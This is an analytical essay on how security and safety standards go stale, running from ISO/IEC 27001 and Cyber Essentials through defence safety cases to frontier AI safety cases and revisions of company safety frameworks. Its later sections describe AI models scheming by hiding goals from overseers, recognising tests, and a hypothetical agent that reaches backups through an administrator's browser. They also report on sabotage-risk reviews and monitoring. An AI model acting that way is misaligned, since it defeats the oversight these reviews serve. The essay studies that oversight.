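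Much of the evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 concerns share prices instead of breaches. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that share prices rose relative to expectations after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a simpler British certificate, but fell after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. An earlier study it cites found a 0.72% gain around 111 American announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Investors may have been judging the cost of certification or the sales it would bring, so neither study shows whether the companies became more secure.

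Researchers at NTNU, a Norwegian university, studied electricity grid operators and predicted that ISO/IEC 27001 certification would improve technical security at small operators and worsen it at large ones. The results for mid-sized operators were inconclusive. Perhaps small operators had few procedures to begin with, while large ones diverted effort into paperwork, but this is a guess.

### Cyber Essentials, a short list of measures

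The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a minimum standard for its suppliers. Its five types of technical control are firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and malware protection. Organisations assess themselves and a certification body verifies their answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

A prescriptive list like this would probably go stale quickly if its owners didn't revise it every year. The five controls remain unchanged, according to *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The detailed requirements in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) now define cloud services and include FIDO2, the technology behind passkeys, under passwordless login. Like ISO/IEC 27001, Cyber Essentials has a stable core and changeable details, but its owners update the details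 far more often.

The most striking evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, using data from the insurer that provides the free cover included with certification.

Organisations with the same policy are more comparable, but they may still differ in how careful they are. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, so those that did were unusual. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Respondents may overestimate their own diligence,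 as the evaluation points out, but if their answers are even roughly right, most of the difference in claims isn't due to certification.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, provides a better test. They analysed 993 Israeli businesses that answered a compulsory survey and knew about a government security directive issued in 2017. Before any correction, firms that took more precautions had more incidents, partly because firms often buy protection after an attack. The researchers therefore used full adoption of the directive to identify firms that had probably improved their security before the year studied. With this correction, they estimated that six basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk.

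The correction is valid only if following the directive affected incidents solely through the precautions, but firms that followed it may also have had more alert staff. One of the six precautions was a strong password policy. The survey's examples included regular resets, which NIST had advised against three years earlier. A list of measures can apparently help even if part of it is out of date.

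*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, gives more reason to doubt lists of measures. It found that the most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a system and installing updates quickly. Cyber Essentials covers both, but the review concludes that how well an organisation carries out a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. For example, asking for a second proof of identity at login cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but in a study of insurance claims by organisations, the same measure had the weakest effect of the eleven studied.

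The review's conclusion that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk goes too far, because the review includes work by Gandal and colleagues suggesting that basic measures reduce incidents considerably. The review's evidence does support checking how people use a control, which management-system audits are meant to do.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI agents

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It has the same seven main clauses as ISO/IEC 27001 and also requires organizations to assess how an AI system could affect people and society. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. The standard predates the wide use of agents and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

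Most of its duties still make sense for a company that gives a model access to its customers' files:

| Duty | What it means for the agent | What an auditor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess risks after a significant change | Consider what the agent could delete or reveal | A dated assessment that follows the company's method |
| Assess effects on people and society | Include customers who never chose to use the agent | A completed impact assessment |
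| Test the system against set criteria | Test its actions as well as its answers | Results that meet the company's own criteria |
| Monitor the system and keep logs | Record every command the agent runs | Logs, and evidence that somebody reads them |
| Correct failures and their causes | Find out why the agent deleted a folder | A report with a cause and a remedy |

The clauses on scope, responsibilities, internal audits and management reviews also apply unchanged. Some controls in Annex A fit less well. The data controls mainly cover the data developers use to build a system, but a web page that an agent reads while working may pose a greater risk to it.

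Reasoning models can often solve harder problems if they are allowed to write for longer, so a company can make its model more capable by changing a setting, without retraining it. The duty to reassess risks covers this only if the company counts the new setting as a significant change.

An auditor could approve everything in the table without running the model. Suppose the company tests its agent on 200 ordinary customer requests and requires it to handle 95% of them correctly. The agent passes, a manager signs the results, and the auditor finds the records in order. But none of the requests contained a hidden instruction, so nobody knows whether the agent would obey one. A good auditor would ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention prompt injection, and could withhold the certificate until it does. The auditor has to know about the attack to do this, which is presumably one reason ISO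 and IEC published separate requirements for these auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025.

Even a thorough audit certifies a company's processes rather than its models. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate doesn't show what its later models can do. Developers address model capabilities in their frontier safety frameworks.

### Who notices a new technique first?

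Defenders of process standards can reply that a committee can't write about a new technique until somebody notices it, and that the people using it are likely to notice first. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar argument about factories, where conditions can change abruptly and the company is better placed than an inspector to see the change and adapt. Prompt injection took more than three years to reach a European standard, but a company that investigated its chatbot's strange answers every month could have discovered it much sooner.

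This is the best argument for process standards, but the certification studies above don't test it. They measured sales, defects, share prices and technical security, not how soon a company responded to a new technique. The argument also depends on employees reporting what they notice. A company has a reason to keep quiet about a hazard if recording it would delay a profitable product.

What one company learns may also stay in its own files. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but treats the plans as confidential, so other companies can't learn from them.

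US agencies have dealt with this problem in software security by sharing information. Only about 5% of known software flaws are ever exploited, so a rule to fix all of them by a deadline would waste much effort. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps companies decide what to fix first. The agency can add flaws without waiting for a new edition of any standard, while a company's duty to install updates stays the same.

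## Standards that require a safety argument

An assurance-argument-based standard requires the developer to argue in a safety case that its product is safe. An auditor, by contrast, can approve a company's management system without deciding whether its product is safe. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current UK standard for military equipment, limits a safety case to a system's safety "for a given application in a given environment". If the system or its environment changes, the argument may no longer hold.

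### A small safety case

Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI agent to tidy its customer records. It could build a safety case in five steps:

1. **Claim.** The firm states what it wants to show, precisely enough that somebody could prove it wrong.
2. **Argument.** It explains why the claim should be true, usually by breaking it into smaller claims.
3. **Evidence.** It supports each smaller claim with test results, inspections or proofs.
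4. **Assumptions.** It writes down what the argument takes for granted.
5. **Counter-evidence.** It looks for anything that points the other way and records what it did about it.

A year later, the firm switches to a newer agent that works by controlling an employee's web browser. Some of those employees are administrators.

| Part | What the firm wrote | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is very unlikely to destroy a customer record permanently. | Still the right claim |
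| Argument | The agent rarely deletes the wrong record, and staff can restore any that it does delete because it can't reach the backups. | Still valid if both halves are true |
| Evidence on mistakes | The agent wrongly deleted two records in 3,000 trial tasks. | Describes the old agent |
| Evidence on backups | The agent's account has no access to the backup server. | True but no longer relevant |
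| Assumption | The agent acts only through its own account. | False |
| Counter-evidence | In one trial, the agent found an administrator's password in an old file. Staff deleted the file. | More worrying than it seemed |

The failed assumption is the most serious problem, because an employee who reran the check on the agent's account would get the same reassuring result as before, even though the agent can now delete the backups through an administrator's browser. The standard needs no revision, because it requires only a convincing argument, which the firm no longer has.

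Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, the main claim is a box at the top. Lines lead down from it through the argument to smaller claims, and circles at the bottom represent evidence. Assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks the types of argument that can link evidence to a claim. Proofs and repeatable measurements come first, followed by statistics, independent reviews and, last, indirect support such as staff competence. The ranking reflects how strongly each type supports a claim, but not how long that support lasts. The account check, for example, ranks near the top but was useless after the switch.

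### From Piper Alpha to defence software

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's fire walls were built when it mainly produced oil. They could resist an oil fire but not a gas explosion, and nobody had upgraded them when the operator added gas processing.

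Britain's offshore rules were mostly detailed requirements for equipment, and inspectors checked platforms against them. In 1990 Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, recommended that each operator should instead identify the major hazards on its own platform and show the regulator how it controlled them, in a document called a safety case. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory, and an operator could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Nuclear and chemical sites already had similar documents, but Piper Alpha made the approach famous.

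UK defence standards changed in a similar way. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued interim versions of two standards, 00-55 on safety-critical software and 00-56 on hazard analysis. Standard 00-55 required contractors to use formal methods, the mathematical proofs that aircraft makers could later use in place of some tests. Engineers disagreed about whether this was practical. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, the standards became an important forum for people who worked on safety-critical software to express their fears and hopes.

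Prescribing methods also made it hard to buy commercial software, because a contractor can't change how another company wrote a program years ago. In December 2004, the Ministry of Defence issued a new edition of 00-56 that required contractors to justify their systems with safety cases instead of following particular processes. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete the following April. Contractors could still offer a proof as evidence, but they had to argue that it was sufficient.

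Contractors still wanted guidance on software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that people had expected 00-56 to provide it, but that several attempts to write it had failed to meet the need. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and the ministry eventually decided to reissue it. In the meantime, *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, presented a separate guide to help software suppliers comply with 00-56. Medical device makers had wanted similar help with agile development, even though their standard already permitted it.

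### UL 4600 and how often the texts changed

UL 4600, the American standard for self-driving vehicles, required a safety case from its first edition in April 2020. It lists the topics the case must address, including sensors and machine learning. A developer therefore has to explain how a car detects pedestrians, but can choose between cameras, radar and lasers. ISO/PAS 8800 later required a similar argument about AI components in ordinary cars.

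If arguments last longer than prescriptions, one might expect committees to revise these standards less often. They didn't:

| Standard | Editions | Average time between editions | Known reasons for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00-56, while it mandated processes | 1991 and 1996, replaced in 2004 | Almost 7 years | A move to safety cases in 2004 |
| 00-56, since it required safety cases | Six editions from 2004 to 2023 | Less than 4 years | Replacing an interim edition in 2007, and clearer contract wording in 2023 |
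| UL 4600 | 2020, 2022 and 2023 | About 18 months | Clearer requirements, changes on sensors and object tracking, and the addition of trucks |

The number of editions is misleading, however, because some revisions had little to do with changes in technique. The main change to 00-56 in 2023 was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout, to avoid commercial ambiguity. The Ministry of Defence still doesn't prescribe methods, and expects contractors to justify their choices in the safety case. It covers some newer techniques in brief notes, including one on AI systems that pass uncertain data to other equipment.

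UL 4600 fits this explanation less well. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for sensors and object tracking, which are tied more closely to the technology than the duty to write a safety case is. Those revisions may have corrected a new standard's early mistakes or responded to new techniques. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition extended the standard to trucks. That edition was still the latest in June 2026, more than three years later.

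### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his description of the actual safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

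The Nimrod safety case relied on thirty years of safe flying, but that record was already stale because the aircraft and its use had changed. Haddon-Cave described these changes in a speech that the UK Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The Nimrods were ageing, the air force kept postponing their retirement, and crews had flown them more intensively since the late 1990s. Crews and engineers had also become used to fuel leaks.

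Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave condemned a bad example and wanted to keep the method. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including their length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and lack of input from the people who operated the equipment. Most of these faults have obvious remedies, but good safety cases need expert time. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at over £3 million. Spending more also doesn't guarantee that anyone will question the assumptions.

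### Confirmation bias and missing evidence

Nancy Leveson, who had worked with John Knight on the experiment with 27 versions of a program, objected to the safety case method itself in 2011. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and dismiss the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A developer's financial interest in releasing the product makes this bias worse. Leveson argued that safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, rather than argue that it is safe, as a safety case requires.

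One reply is to require a search for counter-evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, requires authors to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. A separate team can also attack the case. If the accounting firm had paid someone to find a route to its backups, that person might have thought of the administrators' browsers. Searching for flaws in these ways answers much of Leveson's objection, provided that the critics are independent and can see the evidence. A written argument also helps, because a critic can challenge a particular step.

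It is harder to show that safety cases reduce accidents. Regulators usually introduce them across a whole industry after a disaster, so researchers can't compare similar companies with and without them, as they could for ISO 9001 certification. Regulators also tend to make other reforms at the same time. After Piper Alpha, for example, British offshore operators got a new regulator and new rules on emergency valves as well as safety cases. The accidents that matter most are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to reveal much.

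The argument for safety cases therefore depends mostly on their logic. If testing can't rule out a very rare failure, somebody has to combine the test results with other evidence, and it is better to do that in writing than to rely on a manager's unwritten judgment. This supports requiring a safety case, but gives little reason to believe its conclusions.

### Keeping the case up to date

The text of a standard that requires a safety argument ages slowly because it leaves the updating to each developer. The developers' arguments, called safety cases, can go stale instead. If 200 companies follow a standard that names a technique, one revision can correct the rule for all of them, whereas 200 separate safety cases must each be checked. Outsiders can look up the date of a standard's latest edition, but they may never see a company's safety case.

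Engineers have long found this difficult. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* attributes the difficulty mainly to the lack of a methodical way to examine how a change affects the argument, and partly to growing size and complexity. In its solution, which uses GSN, engineers mark the assumption or evidence that a change calls into question, follow the lines up to every claim that depends on it, and decide which claims need new support. At the accounting firm, they would go from the assumption about the agent's account to the claim about backups, and then to the main claim.

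This works only if the firm wrote the assumption down. Before agents could control browsers, "the agent acts only through its own account" may have seemed too obvious to mention.

Somebody also has to know when to check whether a safety case is out of date. The 1992 offshore regulations required operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years. Regulations in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years and new approval for major changes. Those intervals are reasonable for a steel platform but far too long for an AI agent. In the simple model of staleness, even a case rewritten every six months would often be out of date in a field that changes every year.

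UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case may be false. The accounting firm could count how often the agent tries to use someone else's account, and review its safety case after the first attempt. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a similar system in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. Software would connect parts of the argument to current data and alert the developer when a result no longer supported a claim.

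Indicators detect only the problems that somebody thought to measure, and some give a warning only after a dangerous event. The firm can act earlier if it keeps a list of changes that require a review beforehand, such as installing a new model, connecting the agent to another tool or giving it more permissions. It would also make sense to set an expiry date, after which the agent has to stop until somebody renews the safety case. An expiry date is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will change.

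### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an argument, evidence, objectives and scope. They insist that the objective concern an outcome, that the system is safe enough, so it isn't sufficient to show that the design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. The scope is the set of conditions in which the argument is valid, so a developer who gives a model new tools may need a new case even if the model itself hasn't changed.

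In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards can stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer could instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. Inability is the simplest to argue, because developers don't have to know what a model would try to do.

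In the same year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues developed a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways a model could help someone cause serious damage. It then chooses test tasks that represent the difficult steps and tries hard to get the model to complete them. If the model fails, the developer argues that the model couldn't complete those steps in a real attack either.

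This argument can fail even when the test results are accurate. The developer may have overlooked a type of attack, or someone may later build tools that let the same model do more. The conclusion may also be false for a more capable successor. For example, an inability argument based on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network would have held for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra.

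In October 2025, Anthropic published an early attempt at this kind of argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. With a scope stated in advance, developers don't have to rewrite the case for every small update, but someone still has to notice when a model falls outside it.

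Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a conventional safety case. Its section on misalignment, which covers models that act against their developer's intentions, builds the argument from eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. Later claims concern how likely hidden misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models' abilities might change suddenly as they get larger, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

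Parts of the case had weakened since the previous report in February. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Anthropic also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. A simple indicator, such as the share of conversations the filters checked, might have revealed the gap much sooner.

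### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of these arguments. In March 2026, it objected to Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence that it was aligned (METR, 2026). In May, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

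METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Other evidence had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A safety case can therefore reach the right conclusion for inadequate reasons, and a reviewer who checks only the conclusion will miss this.

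In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As METR's best guess, they agreed with the report, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

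METR's agreement is therefore likely to stop applying as models improve. If the next model can do serious harm without anyone noticing, the developer will have to rely on the arguments about safeguards and alignment, which METR found less convincing. The safety case could then fail even if those arguments are as strong as before.

The review also shows why access to internal material matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. But that version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

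METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

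*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. In Cotra's view, AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or refute. The numbered claims in Anthropic's report are a step towards such claims, but several give the likelihood only as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", so it is unclear what evidence would prove them wrong.

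METR's reviews also came late. Its review on automated research appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. An offshore platform can be stopped from operating until the regulator accepts its safety case, but METR could only publish its opinion.

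## How rules for frontier AI have aged since 2023

Many of the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, began as policies that developers wrote for themselves and were free to rewrite. METR, for example, could judge Anthropic's models only against Anthropic's own policy. Since 2023, developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The oldest framework is just over three years old, but companies have revised their frameworks often enough to show how they age.

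### Fifteen versions from three companies

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Sorting the changes to these frameworks by type takes some judgement, because one version often contains several types of change.

| Version | Date | Days since the last | Main changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
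| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | | |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Replaces fixed tests with an argument that a model is far from dangerous; allows more time between rounds of testing | New test methods, weakening |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Adds and splits thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Clarification, weakening |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at one security level | Weakening |
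| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds risk reports and public safety goals | Weakening, new duties |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Rewords the threshold for automated research | Clarification |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Lets the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews | Strengthening |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Clarification |
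| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Rewords the research threshold again; lets fewer staff see full risk reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Clarification, weakening, strengthening |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | | | |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Adds models that deceive their developers | Probably new test results |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Sharpens definitions; explains risk assessment in more detail | Clarification |
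| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Adds capability levels to track; raises a security standard | Strengthening |
| OpenAI 1 | 18 December 2023 | | | |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Adds misalignment during the company's own use of models; drops persuasion | New risks, weakening |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still the latest on the policy's web page when Anthropic (2026) updated the page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists all four versions of that company's framework.

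Anthropic revised its policy every 128 days on average and Google DeepMind every 233 days, while OpenAI's only completed revision took 484 days. In Baron and colleagues' data, a version of an international computing or telecommunications standard lasted 3.5 years on average, about ten times as long as a version of Anthropic's policy. However, four of Anthropic's eight revisions came in the 19 weeks after version 3.0, which lowered its average, and several of them tidied up the new text. Anthropic's two complete rewrites took 13 and 16 months, close to OpenAI's interval.

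Half of the twelve revisions weakened at least one commitment. New techniques or test results clearly drove fewer than half, including version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. The first version had required tests every three months, a set share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a safety margin large enough for a model trained with six times as much computation. A year later, the company reviewed its compliance and found that staff had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder tests named in the policy with better ones. They also had no reliable way to predict the sixfold margin in one area (Anthropic, 2026). The placeholder tests had gone stale within about a year, while the margin had been poor from the start because nobody had a way to measure it.

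Version 2.0 therefore dropped most of the numbers. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance, and that particular methods may become outdated as research advances. Anthropic replaced prescriptions with an argument, as the Ministry of Defence did when it rewrote its standard 00-56.

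Companies can also add a new risk to their safety frameworks much faster than a committee can add one to a standard. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 and several other models sometimes schemed, meaning that they pursued a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. A month later, Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, pointed out that OpenAI's framework didn't cover scheming. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The second, from February 2025, also dealt with deceptive models (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*), and OpenAI's second version did so in April. These updates came two and four months after the test results, while a European standard covering prompt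 injection came more than three years after the technique was first demonstrated.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and reworded it in three of the policy versions it issued in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out the lower threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

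Since July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as developers would otherwise make in two. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally add up to a ninefold improvement each year, the doubled pace would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

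Anthropic also decided in the July wording that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research a lot while other causes slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. This case had come up in discussion, and the decision made the threshold harder to reach. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July text covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. In November, the company announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A sceptic might have expected it to keep rewording the threshold to avoid crossing it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcement doesn't contradict the system card (the report on a model's tests) dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that its newest released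 model had not crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that models had already crossed it in July.

Forecasts can make a threshold useful earlier, since safeguards take time to build. But crossing the research threshold no longer has the consequences it might once have had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold and the company heavily redacts its risk report. Anthropic also plans stronger security and monitoring, but says it can't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

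### Upkeep or retreat?

A company may revise its safety framework to keep up with new techniques or to drop a promise that has become inconvenient. A single revision can do both, and the company will usually describe it as an improvement.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the most disputed case. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unless others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

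In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a company that included such a warning is free to change its mind, but people may still reasonably expect it to keep a prominent promise.

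Anthropic changed its mind, for strategic reasons, about what one company should promise. No new technique or test result had made the promise to pause obsolete, and the company writes that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer stops and careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. The same version also stopped listing the safeguards for future models because fixed lists had proved "overly rigid", and that change does look like upkeep.

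Version 2.2 is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual skill or access who tries to steal a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they would more probably get round its safeguards than steal it. That is plausible, but Anthropic first applied the standard eight days after the change, to Claude Opus 4, and may also have found that it couldn't meet the original version in time.

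OpenAI's second version drew similar criticism. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new structure more sensible and praised its attention to misalignment inside the company, but said it was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

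OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz was not convinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The original framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which seems like a severe harm.

A framework that goes a long time without revision may also be out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI's framework was 16 months old. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the company stopped its models from running code in research clusters until it had secured the clusters. Preliminary tests also suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced an approach that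 would go beyond the existing framework.

OpenAI changed its practices before it revised its 2025 framework. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also began monitoring all training and tests in which its stronger models used tools, having previously concentrated on the runs it thought most dangerous. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put Astra in the highest category, still citing the 2025 framework.

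A policy can also change while its version number stays the same. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its dated safety goals in a separate roadmap. One goal was to find ways round its safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, and then removed it from the roadmap. Version 3.4 of the policy didn't change. Like NIST's separate lists of approved algorithms, the roadmap can be updated without a new version of the main document, but this also lets Anthropic lower a goal without issuing a new policy. Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

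To judge whether a revision updates the rules or backs away from them, a reader can compare what the old and new texts would require for an existing model. If the new text requires less, the company should be able to cite evidence about the danger or the safeguard, not only the difficulty of complying. Anthropic makes this comparison easier for its smaller revisions by publishing marked-up copies that show every change, but it lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most.

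### What compute thresholds measure

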